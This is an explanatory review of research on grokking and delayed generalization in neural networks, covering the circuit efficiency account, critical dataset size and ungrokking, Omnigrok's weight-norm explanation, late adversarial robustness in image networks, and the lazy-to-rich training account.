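# Delayed Generalization Beyond Modular Arithmetic and in Language Model Pretraining

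## What is grokking, and how does circuit efficiency explain it?

Grokking occurs when a neural network answers almost all of its training examples correctly early on, but starts to get unseen examples right only after much more training on the same data. Researchers at OpenAI and Google described and named the pattern in 2022, after they saw it in small networks learning arithmetic tables. Delayed generalization is a broader term for any lag between success on training data and success on new data, whether the late improvement is sudden or gradual.

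The pattern was surprising because once training error is low and flat, little else in the network normally changes. The best-developed explanation, called circuit efficiency, is that the network contains two mechanisms that both fit the training data, a stored table of answers and a general rule. On this account, a common training technique called weight decay slowly shifts the network from using the table to using the rule, because the rule can fit the data with smaller weights. Researchers developed this explanation on arithmetic. How far it applies to photographs, grammar or language model pretraining depends on conditions that the arithmetic setup almost guarantees.

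### The basic terms, on one example

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. An experimenter picks some of them at random as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set. Training accuracy and test accuracy are the shares of each set that the network answers correctly. Random guessing is right about 1 time in 113.

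The network is a long formula with many thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. For each question, it computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest logit counts as the network's answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the training questions. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

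A network that already gets every answer right can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, which it typically does by growing its weights. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 5 and the 112 wrong answers each have a logit of 0. The network is right, but the probability on the right answer is only 57%. Doubling every logit raises that probability to 99.5% and cuts the loss from 0.56 to 0.005.

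Weight decay has the opposite effect. It steadily shrinks the weights, either directly through a training rule or through a penalty in the loss on their squared norm. The parameter norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares.

### What the first experiments found

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on such tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

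The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, the median time to generalize rose by 40–50% for each percentage point of training data removed when the training set was 25–30% of the table. With plentiful data, the training and test curves moved nearly together. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the other interventions tried. But the famous million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on it.

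In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a trained network to find out what changes inside it during the long flat stretch before it generalizes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs (about 3,830 questions) and fairly strong weight decay. The network fitted its training questions quickly and generalized after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

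The network ended up with a trigonometric rule. It represents each number as an angle, so adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations, and a full turn accounts for the wrap-around. For a candidate answer *c*, the logit is a sum of terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is one of a few fixed frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. A wrong answer may come close at one frequency but will usually fall short at another, so the correct answer has the largest sum. The main network used five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting them from the logits reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

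Because they knew the rule, they could track how it formed, and they found that the jump in test accuracy is the last stage of a gradual process. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output at successive points in training and measured how much the training loss rose, which indicates how far the network already relies on the rule for its training answers. Up to epoch 1,400, the network was memorizing and did not rely on the rule. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, its reliance on the rule grew and the sum of squared weights fell, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorized solution disappeared and the weights shrank sharply.

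Nanda and colleagues also found that grokking depends on a shortage of data. When they trained the network on 60% or more of the table, it generalized without a delay. In ordinary five-digit addition, the training and test losses fell together when they drew new random sums at each step, because the network almost never saw the same sum twice. When they trained it on only 700 sums, repeated many times, a gap opened between the two losses and the test loss fell only later.

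### Two circuits under one penalty

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed these observations into a theory with testable predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still describes grokking in their terms.

A circuit, in their loose usage, is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. A memorizing circuit stores the answers to training examples and fails on new ones; a generalizing circuit computes answers by a rule and so works on both. The loss has two parts:

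L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here θ denotes all the weights, L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm and α sets the strength of weight decay. The first term rewards large logits and the second penalizes large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm.

Suppose a network has both circuits and already answers every training question correctly. The two circuits favor the same answers on the training questions, so the network can get a little more of its logit from the efficient circuit and a little less from the other without changing the cross-entropy. This shift reduces the weight penalty. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, can therefore keep lowering the total long after training accuracy has reached 100%. On the test questions, the two circuits disagree. Test accuracy jumps when the generalizing circuit's logit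 for the right answer overtakes the memorizing circuit's logit for a wrong one, so a smooth shift between circuits can look like a sudden event.

Varma and colleagues list three conditions that together suffice for grokking: the network has a generalizing circuit alongside the memorizing one, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. Without the third condition, the network would generalize from the start and there would be no delay.

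They checked the logic in a simulation much simpler than a network, with two fixed lookup tables standing in for the circuits. Both tables give the right answers on the training set, but on the test set only the generalizing table is right, and the memorizing table is confidently wrong. Training adjusts only how strongly each table contributes. At equal strength, the generalizing table has a norm of 1 and the memorizing table a norm of 2. To control the speed of learning, each strength is the product of two numbers, and how fast one grows depends on the size of the other. A table's strength therefore grows much more slowly if its second number starts at 0.005 than if it starts at 1.

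The simulation reproduces the grokking curves when the generalizing table has a low norm and learns slowly. That table starts to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then displaces the memorizing one, and the total norm falls. When Varma and colleagues raised the norm of the generalizing table from 1 to 4, the test loss never fell. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss and the delay disappeared. They did not simulate removing the generalizing table, which would leave the model with no way to answer the test questions.

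The generalizing circuit need not fully displace the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues prove that in their simple model the best division of strength between circuits depends on how quickly logits grow as weights grow. If they grow fast enough, the most efficient circuit gets all the strength. If not, each circuit keeps a share, which is smaller the more parameter norm the circuit needs to produce given logits. The simulation's settings fall in the second case, and the formula gives the generalizing table eight times the strength of the memorizing one. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce the curves, but not that real networks produce them this way, and Varma and colleagues present it only as a check on the logic.

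### Why shrinking the weights can turn into generalizing

The slow phase has a solid mathematical basis that doesn't depend on circuits. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates it with a two-weight model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches roughly (0, 2) in about ten steps. The model now fits the example, but it does so by doubling the second number and ignoring the first. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits towards the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1), where the model adds the two numbers. During this second phase, the squared norm falls from 4 to 2. The phase takes a few hundred steps, and more when the decay is weaker.

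Musat proves more generally that, with very small learning rates and very weak decay, once the network has fitted its data, training follows the steepest decrease in norm that preserves the fit. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes a similar two-phase process and finds that the slow phase begins after a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so halving the decay doubles that time.

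Neither result guarantees that the network will generalize, as Boursier and colleagues say. If the true rule in Musat's example had been "double the second number", the same drift would have moved the model away from the right answer. The theorem by Boursier and colleagues also excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the training classes perfectly, such as modular addition under cross-entropy. So the mathematics supports a slow drift towards small weights, but the claim that small weights correspond to the general rule needs a separate argument.

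### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues base that argument on the number of training examples. Suppose a network has settled on a training set, and one example is added. If the network already gets the new example right, the same weights fit the larger set just as well. If it gets the example wrong, it needs a larger weight norm to fix the error. A generalizing circuit always gets the new example right, but a memorizing circuit almost never does, because it has to store each new answer separately. As the dataset grows, the norm needed for memorizing therefore rises, while the norm needed for generalizing stays flat.

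With only a handful of training examples, the memorizing circuit should be more efficient than the generalizing circuit because it has few answers to store. With enough examples, the generalizing circuit becomes more efficient. The critical dataset size is the number of training examples at which the two are equally efficient.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule needs 400 units of squared norm to produce logits of a given size, and a table needs 0.5 units per training example.

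| Training examples | Cost of the table | Cost of the rule | Cheaper circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | 400 | table |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | neither |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 400 | rule |

The crossover is at 400 / 0.5 = 800 examples. This example assumes that the size of the weights the table needs grows linearly with the number of examples, but the theory only requires that it grows. If the task had only 600 possible questions, no training set could be large enough to make the rule more efficient than the table. Varma and colleagues mention this possibility for small tasks.

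The crossover does not depend on the strength of weight decay, α. The table adds ½α × 0.5 to the loss per example and the rule adds ½α × 400 in total, so doubling α doubles both penalties and leaves the crossover at 800 examples. Stronger decay should change how soon the network reaches the circuit with the smaller penalty, but not which circuit that is. Because weaker decay lets logits grow larger, this result assumes that both penalties grow in the same proportion as the logits grow. The simple model of Varma and colleagues builds in this assumption, but whether it holds in a real network is an empirical question.

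### Predictions and tests

Varma and colleagues first tested how parameter norm changes with the number of training examples in networks that memorize and networks that generalize. To get networks that could only memorize, they trained on random labels, which follow no rule. To get generalizing networks, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept the networks in which the trigonometric rule accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. At equal logits, the norm rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks but not in the generalizing ones, as the explanation predicts. However, norms varied widely between random initializations, and the memorizing networks with the smallest norms had smaller norms than the generalizing networks.

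Circuit efficiency also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalize. If a network has already grokked and training continues on a much smaller set, below the crossover, memorization becomes more efficient again and the network should stop generalizing. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued on subsets of seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples, with ten random seeds for each size. Training accuracy stayed perfect. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero on the small subsets and held on the larger ones, with a sharp transition between them.

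The best evidence for the circuit efficiency explanation is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing. Neural networks usually forget because they are trained on new material, but these networks were trained only on some of the examples they had already seen. A theory that treats memorizing as only an early phase of training would give no reason to expect them to return to it.

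To test the effect of weight decay, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with different strengths of decay and plotted final test accuracy against the size of the subset. For modular addition, the curves were almost identical, as the theory predicts. For most, but not all, of the datasets from other arithmetic and permutation tasks, the transition point was independent of weight decay.

The third prediction, semi-grokking, is less firm. When the training set is close to the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network trained from scratch might end up with a mixture of them and middling test accuracy. The theory also allows it to settle on one circuit or the other. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of twenty sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, and an example run finished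 at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. One run, which they describe as cherry-picked, had 1,532 training examples. It reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then went to 100% as its parameter norm suddenly fell.

Six clear cases in 200 show that semi-grokking occurs. They are weaker evidence for a balance between two circuits, because the long plateaus suggest a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. Varma and colleagues also speculate that this may be happening, and guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized completely with more time.

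### How firm is the threshold?

The critical size was less clear-cut in experiments than in the derivation. Varma and colleagues saw about 70% test accuracy in a fresh network with roughly 2,000 examples, and the same accuracy after ungrokking with only 800 to 1,000. If only relative efficiency mattered, the starting point would make no difference. They also found that networks that started from the general rule ended with lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the fresh networks had not found the best available solution. They conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the outcome also depends on where training starts and which circuits it happens to find.

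The measured critical size also depends on how long the networks are trained. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks from scratch on modular addition and subtraction for at most 30,000 epochs. They found no grokking with 25% of the table or less, and they call 25% the critical size. But the network in the cherry-picked run above generalized from 1,532 examples, 12% of the table, after 18 million epochs. Singh and colleagues measured the smallest dataset from which a network generalizes within a given training budget. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, the critical size is the dataset size at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient, which can be far lower.

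One result seems to contradict the cancellation of α. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on about 840 examples with a modulus of 53. The networks never generalized at a weight decay of 1, but they did at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the memorized table was so small that only strong decay could make the network favor the rule, which can't happen if α cancels. But weaker decay also slows the drift, so the networks at 1 may have run out of time. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

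Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, repeatedly trained a model of under 12,000 parameters to compute (*a*·*b* + *c*·*d*) modulo 10, a task with 10,000 possible questions. None of ten runs generalized with around 800 training examples, four did with 2,000, and all ten did with 3,000. Ootani connects this threshold with the critical size of Varma and colleagues. The connection is loose, since Ootani counted runs that reached 70% accuracy on held-out questions within about 1,500 epochs and did not measure efficiency. Ootani's example curves, for the simpler task of adding two digits, also show only a narrow gap between training and test accuracy, so the outcome is better described as generalization or its absence than as grokking in the strict sense. Changing only the number of processor threads reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 matched pairs of runs, so a single training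 curve is weak evidence.

Measurements of the norm fit this account. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 training configurations, 14 of which had a real delay. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The speed at which the norm fell predicted the length of the delay, but its size at memorization did not. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) adds that, for a fixed setup, grokking happens at nearly the same norm each time. That norm is about 49, 55 and 63 for weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3, respectively. This variation does not contradict the theory, because the norm at grokking concerns when a network generalizes, not how many examples it takes for the rule to become more efficient than memorization.

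*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) argues that the weight norm is a poor measure of complexity, because a network with no nonlinear parts can only compute a linear function, however large or small its weights are. The paper proposes counting, roughly, how many different linear functions a network pieces together. On three small tasks, this count had a simpler relationship with test loss than the norm did. The count may well describe the change better, but the norm is what matters for the claim that weight decay causes the change, because weight decay acts on the norm.

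### What the authors leave open

Varma and colleagues consider their theory's dependence on weight decay its biggest limitation, because grokking also occurs without it. They suspect that gradient descent has some built-in tendency with a similar effect, which adds to weight decay when both are present. Their experiments do not test this. A smaller problem is that their formula puts weight decay in the loss, while their experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights directly in a separate step. The formula therefore describes the balance of forces but is not exactly what training minimizes.

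The circuit efficiency theory assumes that generalizing circuits are slower to learn but doesn't explain why. It also doesn't explain why the delay before generalization grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" makes only modest claims about realistic tasks. It expects circuits, efficiency and speed of learning to remain useful ideas, but a language model needs many circuits at once, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and no single one fits the training data perfectly. This makes efficiency harder to define. Parameter norm is also only one of several limits on a network, and circuits may compete for space in its internal signals or interfere with one another. Finally, the sharp jump in arithmetic depends on there being only two clusters of circuits, one quick to learn, inefficient and useless on new cases, and the other slow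 to learn, efficient and general. With many intermediate circuits, the same pressure toward efficiency could produce gradual improvement rather than grokking.

The account can explain a late improvement in some other setting if these conditions hold there:

- **Repeated, limited data.** The network sees the same examples often enough to memorize them.
- **An available rule.** Some circuit that the network can learn fits the training data and also works on the new cases in the test.
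- **Pressure on the norm.** Weight decay, or something with the same effect, makes large weights costly.
- **A cheaper rule.** At equal training loss the rule needs less parameter norm than the table, so the dataset is above the critical size.
- **A slower rule.** The network learns to memorize first.
- **Enough training.** The run continues long enough after memorization for the weights to shift.
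- **A gap between the two, if the jump is to be sharp.** Few circuits of middling efficiency and middling generality lie between the table and the rule.

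## Does grokking happen on images, text and molecules?

Grokking happens on images, text and molecules, but so far only when experimenters set up the training to produce it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) got late improvements on handwritten digits, film reviews and small molecules by starting networks with unusually large weights and training them on little data. With the usual starting weights, they saw no grokking on any of the three. Image networks under more ordinary training do improve late in one respect, becoming harder to fool with deliberately altered images.

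### Training and test loss at a fixed norm

Liu and colleagues measure how a network's training and test loss depend on its parameter norm. For a given norm, they search for the weights with the lowest training loss by training the network as usual and rescaling its weights to that norm after every step. They then record the training loss and test loss at those weights. Repeating this for many norms gives two curves, the reduced training loss and the reduced test loss.

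With little data, the curve of training loss against weight norm looks like an L. Very small weights can't fit the data, so the loss starts high. Beyond some norm it drops to nearly zero and stays there, because a network can always have extra weights that do nothing. The test loss curve looks like a U, with its lowest point near an intermediate norm, w_c. Above w_c, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data.

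A network that starts well above w_c quickly finds one of these bad solutions nearby. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm, and the network generalizes once the norm reaches about w_c. Unlike the circuit efficiency account, this explanation requires only a mismatch between two curves, with no assumptions about circuits.

### How long the wait should be

The length of the delay follows from how fast weight decay shrinks the norm. Suppose each training step multiplies the norm by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate (the size of each step) and γ is the strength of the decay. If nothing else changes the norm, a network that starts at norm w₀ has, after *t* steps, the norm

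w(t) = w₀(1 − ηγ)^t ≈ w₀e^(−ηγt)

Setting this equal to w_c and solving for *t* gives the delay in steps:

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ)

Liu and colleagues write the delay as ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, which measures time in units of 1/η steps.

A network that starts at twice the good norm has ln(w₀/w_c) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 1, each step removes 0.03% of the norm, so the network needs about 2,300 steps to reach the good norm. With a weight decay of 0.03, it needs about 77,000. The starting norm matters much less than the weight decay, since starting at four times the good norm instead of twice only doubles the number of steps.

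This calculation assumes decoupled decay, in which AdamW shrinks the weights directly. The older Adam optimizer instead adds the weight penalty to the gradient, then divides the result by the typical size of recent gradients. Once the training loss is flat, that division largely cancels γ, and the formula no longer holds. Liu and colleagues report using AdamW for their digit experiments and their timing tests on modular addition, but plain Adam for the reviews, the molecules and a small demonstration.

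The demonstration used the learning rate and decay values in the example above. A small network learned to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. When its initial weights had twice the usual norm, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. When its initial weights had half the usual norm, it generalized quickly at every decay value. The delay was inversely proportional to the decay, as decoupled decay should produce, so Liu and colleagues may have used AdamW here too.

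Later work supports the formula as a rough guide. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) derives the same timescale, 1/(ηγ), as the number of past steps whose updates still count in AdamW's current weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) tested a similar law on 293 runs of modular arithmetic and parity tasks. The delay scaled as expected with weight decay, learning rate and the logarithm of the norm ratio. But AdamW shrank the weights about 1.4 times as fast as ηγ implies, and predictions of the delay made at the moment of memorization were off by 35% on average.

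### Digits, reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000, multiplied the starting weights by a constant (9 in the timing tests), and trained a three-layer network with AdamW. The network soon fitted the training images, but its test accuracy rose much later. The delay was inversely proportional to the weight decay for strengths between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, networks generalized sooner than this relationship predicts.

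The loss function mattered too. The main MNIST runs used the squared error between the network's outputs and a target of 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, Liu and colleagues had to multiply the starting weights by 100. Test accuracy then reached 30–40% early, stayed there for a long time, and rose to about 75%. They count this as grokking, but a network that gets a third of new digits right is already generalizing to some extent, so "delayed generalization" is the better term.

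The text task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative with an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. With 1,000 reviews, starting weights 6 times the usual size and a weight decay of 1, the network fitted its training set within about 100 steps, but test accuracy began to rise only around step 1,000. The rise was less sharp than on MNIST. The comparison run generalized early, but it used no weight decay as well as the usual starting weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

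Liu and colleagues trained a graph network on QM9, a database of small molecules, to predict polarizability (how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons). With 200 training molecules and starting weights 3 times the usual size, test loss dropped sharply only at around 10,000 steps. With the usual starting weights, there was no such delay. Neither run used weight decay (γ = 0), a setting for which the formula predicts an infinite delay. Liu and colleagues infer that training has some built-in tendency that has the same effect as weight decay.

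A longer run on MNIST creates a bigger problem for the norm account. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a similar network on 1,000 digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy still rose late, after about 100,000 steps, even though the norm kept growing, so a shrinking norm can't explain the rise in this network. After about a million steps, test accuracy began to fall, eventually to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In a control run with weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly and then levelled off. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports a late collapse on modular addition as well.

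### Why arithmetic needs no enlarged weights

Liu and colleagues concede that enlarging the initial weights is somewhat artificial and doesn't explain why arithmetic groks with the usual ones. They argue that arithmetic groks because it depends far more than digit recognition on how the network represents its inputs. In modular addition, each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, and the network has to learn a useful representation of it. With a bad representation, the network can memorize the training sums but only guess at new ones, while a good one can let it get every sum right. For digits, the raw pixels are already a good representation, and a better one might raise test accuracy from 95% to 100%.

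They tested this by controlling the code. For a toy addition task, they mixed random codes with an orderly one in which the number *k* has the value *k*, and trained networks on different mixtures. The mixture had little effect on the training loss but a large effect on the test loss. For MNIST, they mixed the raw images with images that directly encoded the label, such as a "2" with every pixel set to 2. In this case, the mixture had little effect on either loss.

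A bad code also requires larger weights. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition in the normal way, the norm of its weights grew while it memorized, then fell below its starting value as it generalized. When they instead held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Because they changed the norm directly, this is good evidence that it contributes to the delay in arithmetic.

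If this explanation is right, networks should grok on images when the task is arithmetic. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports such a case with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The models generalized late when each class had one image, but with four images per class the delay shrank so much that validation accuracy rose sharply before training accuracy had levelled off. Ordinary photographs vary far more within a class, which may be another reason networks trained on them rarely show the delay.

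### Late robustness under ordinary training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for delayed generalization without enlarging the weights. They suspected that a network might keep improving on other examples after its test accuracy had stopped rising. They chose adversarial examples, which are test images with small changes calculated to make the network answer wrongly. A network is robust if it still answers them correctly.

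Humayun and colleagues' main example is an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They used the usual starting weights and no weight decay. Robustness began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. They saw the same pattern on two other sets of photographs, on 1,000 MNIST digits, and in a 12-layer language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare's works.

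The usual attack follows the gradient of the network's loss, so testing with it can overestimate the robustness of a very confident network, whose gradient is close to zero. Humayun and colleagues therefore also used AutoAttack, a set of several different attacks, and found that robustness to it rose late as well.

They explain the rise by the shape of the function the network computes. With the common ReLU activation, this function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. During training, creases first pile up around the training images, then move away towards the boundaries between classes. A small change to an image then crosses fewer creases, so its effect on the output is more predictable. In their experiments, this migration always began before the late improvement. They say they don't know why the migration happens so late.

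The title's "always" is too strong. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over each batch of examples, prevented or greatly delayed late robustness on CIFAR-10. When Humayun and colleagues trained a network with batch normalization on the full ImageNet collection of photographs, the number of creases near the images kept increasing and no migration appeared. They note that nearly all modern high-performing networks use batch normalization.

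Some evidence connects late robustness with grokking. When Humayun and colleagues enlarged the starting weights on MNIST, test accuracy and robustness both rose late. In a transformer learning modular addition, the creases migrated during grokking. More training data also makes both kinds of improvement happen earlier.

But the two differ in what the network can already do during the delay. In the CIFAR-10 runs, it already handles ordinary test cases well and fails only on out-of-distribution cases that an attacker has built. Weight decay also seems to act differently. Raising it from 0 to 1 on MNIST delayed robustness, whereas stronger decay usually shortens the delay in arithmetic. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) notes that similar learning curves can have different causes. Late robustness is delayed generalization, but nothing so far shows that it has the same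 cause as late test accuracy.

### Deeper networks

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) also enlarged the starting weights, to 8 times the usual size, and trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST with a weight decay of 0.01. With 5,000 training images, deeper networks were slower both to fit the training set and to generalize. With 7,000, the 4-layer network showed no significant grokking, while test accuracy in the deeper networks rose in two surges. In the 12-layer network, the second surge came after training accuracy had peaked.

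Depth does not always have this effect. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that plain 4-layer networks failed to generalize on addition modulo 97, while 8-layer networks with shortcut connections between layers grokked. In the experiments of Humayun and colleagues, delayed robustness appeared earlier in training when networks had more layers.

Fan and colleagues also question whether the norm explains the timing. They compared networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data. The norms fell along nearly the same smooth path, although test accuracy behaved differently. Test accuracy tracked feature rank more closely than it tracked the norm. Feature rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a layer's outputs use. In the runs that grokked, rank started to fall when test accuracy started to rise.

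The overlapping norms are weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues than they seem, because in *Omnigrok* more data widens the range of norms at which a network generalizes. Two networks could therefore follow the same path and enter that range at different times. A result on weight decay is harder to reconcile with their account. With 5,000 images, Fan and colleagues found grokking at a weight decay of 0.01 but no delay at 0.005, where the formula predicts a delay twice as long.

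### Delays made by penalizing flat solutions

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) delayed generalization on two larger image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They added a term to the loss that pushed networks away from flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Validation accuracy stayed low until they removed the term, after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet-100, and then rose sharply. They got similar results when fine-tuning two small pretrained language models to grade the sentiment of sentences.

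These networks were already generalizing before the improvement, but less well. With the term in place throughout, accuracy ended at about 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% at best, and at 38% on ImageNet-100, compared with 43%. The experimenters also determined when accuracy improved, since it rose when they removed the term. Han and colleagues say it is unclear whether such delays share a mechanism with standard grokking.

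Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tried the reverse and pushed networks towards flat solutions. On modular addition, none of the 180 runs with this push alone generalized, even though their solutions were the flattest. Of 200 runs with weight decay, with or without the push, 99% generalized. Adding the push to weight decay cut the number of epochs needed by up to a factor of four, though each step required more computation. So in arithmetic, flatness can speed up generalization, but it can't replace weight decay.

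Harwani also found a speed-up in the *Omnigrok* set-ups for digits and reviews. For the reviews, a network counted as having generalized once it reached 54% accuracy. That threshold is too low to show grokking in the strict sense, because guessing gives about 50%.

### Models that are not neural networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in models with no layers or circuits. One was a linear model trained on two examples. Its inputs were a number *x*, which was all it needed, and three distractors, *x*², *x*³ and sin(100*x*). They set the initial weights to 0.0005 on *x* and 0.9 on each distractor. Validation accuracy lagged well behind training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, and had nearly caught up by epoch 2,000. They acknowledge that they needed these unusual initial weights to get a clear delay.

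Gaussian processes, their other main case, grokked without such help. A Gaussian process predicts the answer for a new point from the answers at similar training points, and training tunes a few numbers that define similarity. With typical starting values for these numbers, Gaussian processes grokked on two small artificial tasks. In one task, the answer depended on three of the 40 inputs and the rest were noise. Final validation accuracy was high but not always perfect.

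In both the linear model and these Gaussian processes, the delayed improvement disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the part of the loss that penalizes complexity. This fits the broad idea behind *Omnigrok*, in which a complicated fit is easy to find and a slow pressure then leads to a simpler one. They also fitted a sine wave with a Gaussian process that had only two numbers to tune, so they could map every possible solution. It grokked from one of three starting points, where error was low and complexity high. Unlike in *Omnigrok*, the good solutions did not lie in a shell around a single norm w_c.

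Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay by changing only the data. They added between 10 and 40 random, useless inputs to six small arithmetic tasks and trained a neural network with one hidden layer. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of useless inputs. Real data often contains irrelevant details, so this could in principle cause delays without anyone enlarging the weights, but Miller and colleagues tested it only on artificial tasks.

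Under ordinary training, test accuracy has improved late on arithmetic and, with Gaussian processes, on artificial problems, while robustness has improved late in image networks without batch normalization. On digits, reviews, molecules and photographs, experimenters produced late gains in test accuracy by enlarging the starting weights, usually with a reduced training set, or by adding a penalty that they later removed. These results show that networks can grok on natural data, but they give no reason to expect it in a normal training run.

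## Does delayed generalization need weight decay?

Delayed generalization does not need weight decay. The best-known run by Power and colleagues generalized late without it, as did the molecule network in *Omnigrok*, and researchers have since derived such delays mathematically in simple models. But in runs that do use weight decay, its strength often determines how long the delay lasts.

The evidence contradicts the claim that a network needs weight decay to generalize late. It supports the claim that adding weight decay to a network that can fit its training data will produce late generalization, but only under extra conditions. Over a middle range of settings, it also supports the claim that weight decay sets the waiting time, so that doubling the decay halves the delay.

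### From fixed features to learned features

Circuit efficiency attributes the delay to competition between two circuits. A rival explanation is based on the network's features, the quantities it computes from its input and combines into an answer. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little that the features stay nearly fixed and the network only learns how to combine them, much like a linear model. Training is "rich" when the features change to suit the task.

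Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network groks when it moves from lazy to rich training. It first fits the training data using its initial features, and learns better ones only after the training loss is already low. They expect a delay when the initial features suit the task poorly, the network starts out in lazy training, and the training set is medium-sized. With too little data the network never generalizes, and with a lot of data the test loss falls along with the training loss.

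Unlike circuit efficiency, this account predicts that the delay depends on how lazy the network is at the start, even without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues varied laziness directly and could produce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, digit recognition and modular addition. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear networks first, lists several ways to remove the delay: smaller starting weights, smaller outputs, larger targets or smaller inputs. Each forces the weights to change substantially before the network can fit its data, so the features change from the start.

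The *Omnigrok* results on digits are consistent with both accounts, because enlarging the starting weights also makes a network lazier. With large weights, a small proportional change is enough to fit the training data. But the lazy-to-rich account does not require the weight norm to fall, so it is easier to reconcile with the long run on digits in which Prakash and Martin saw test accuracy rise while the norm kept growing.

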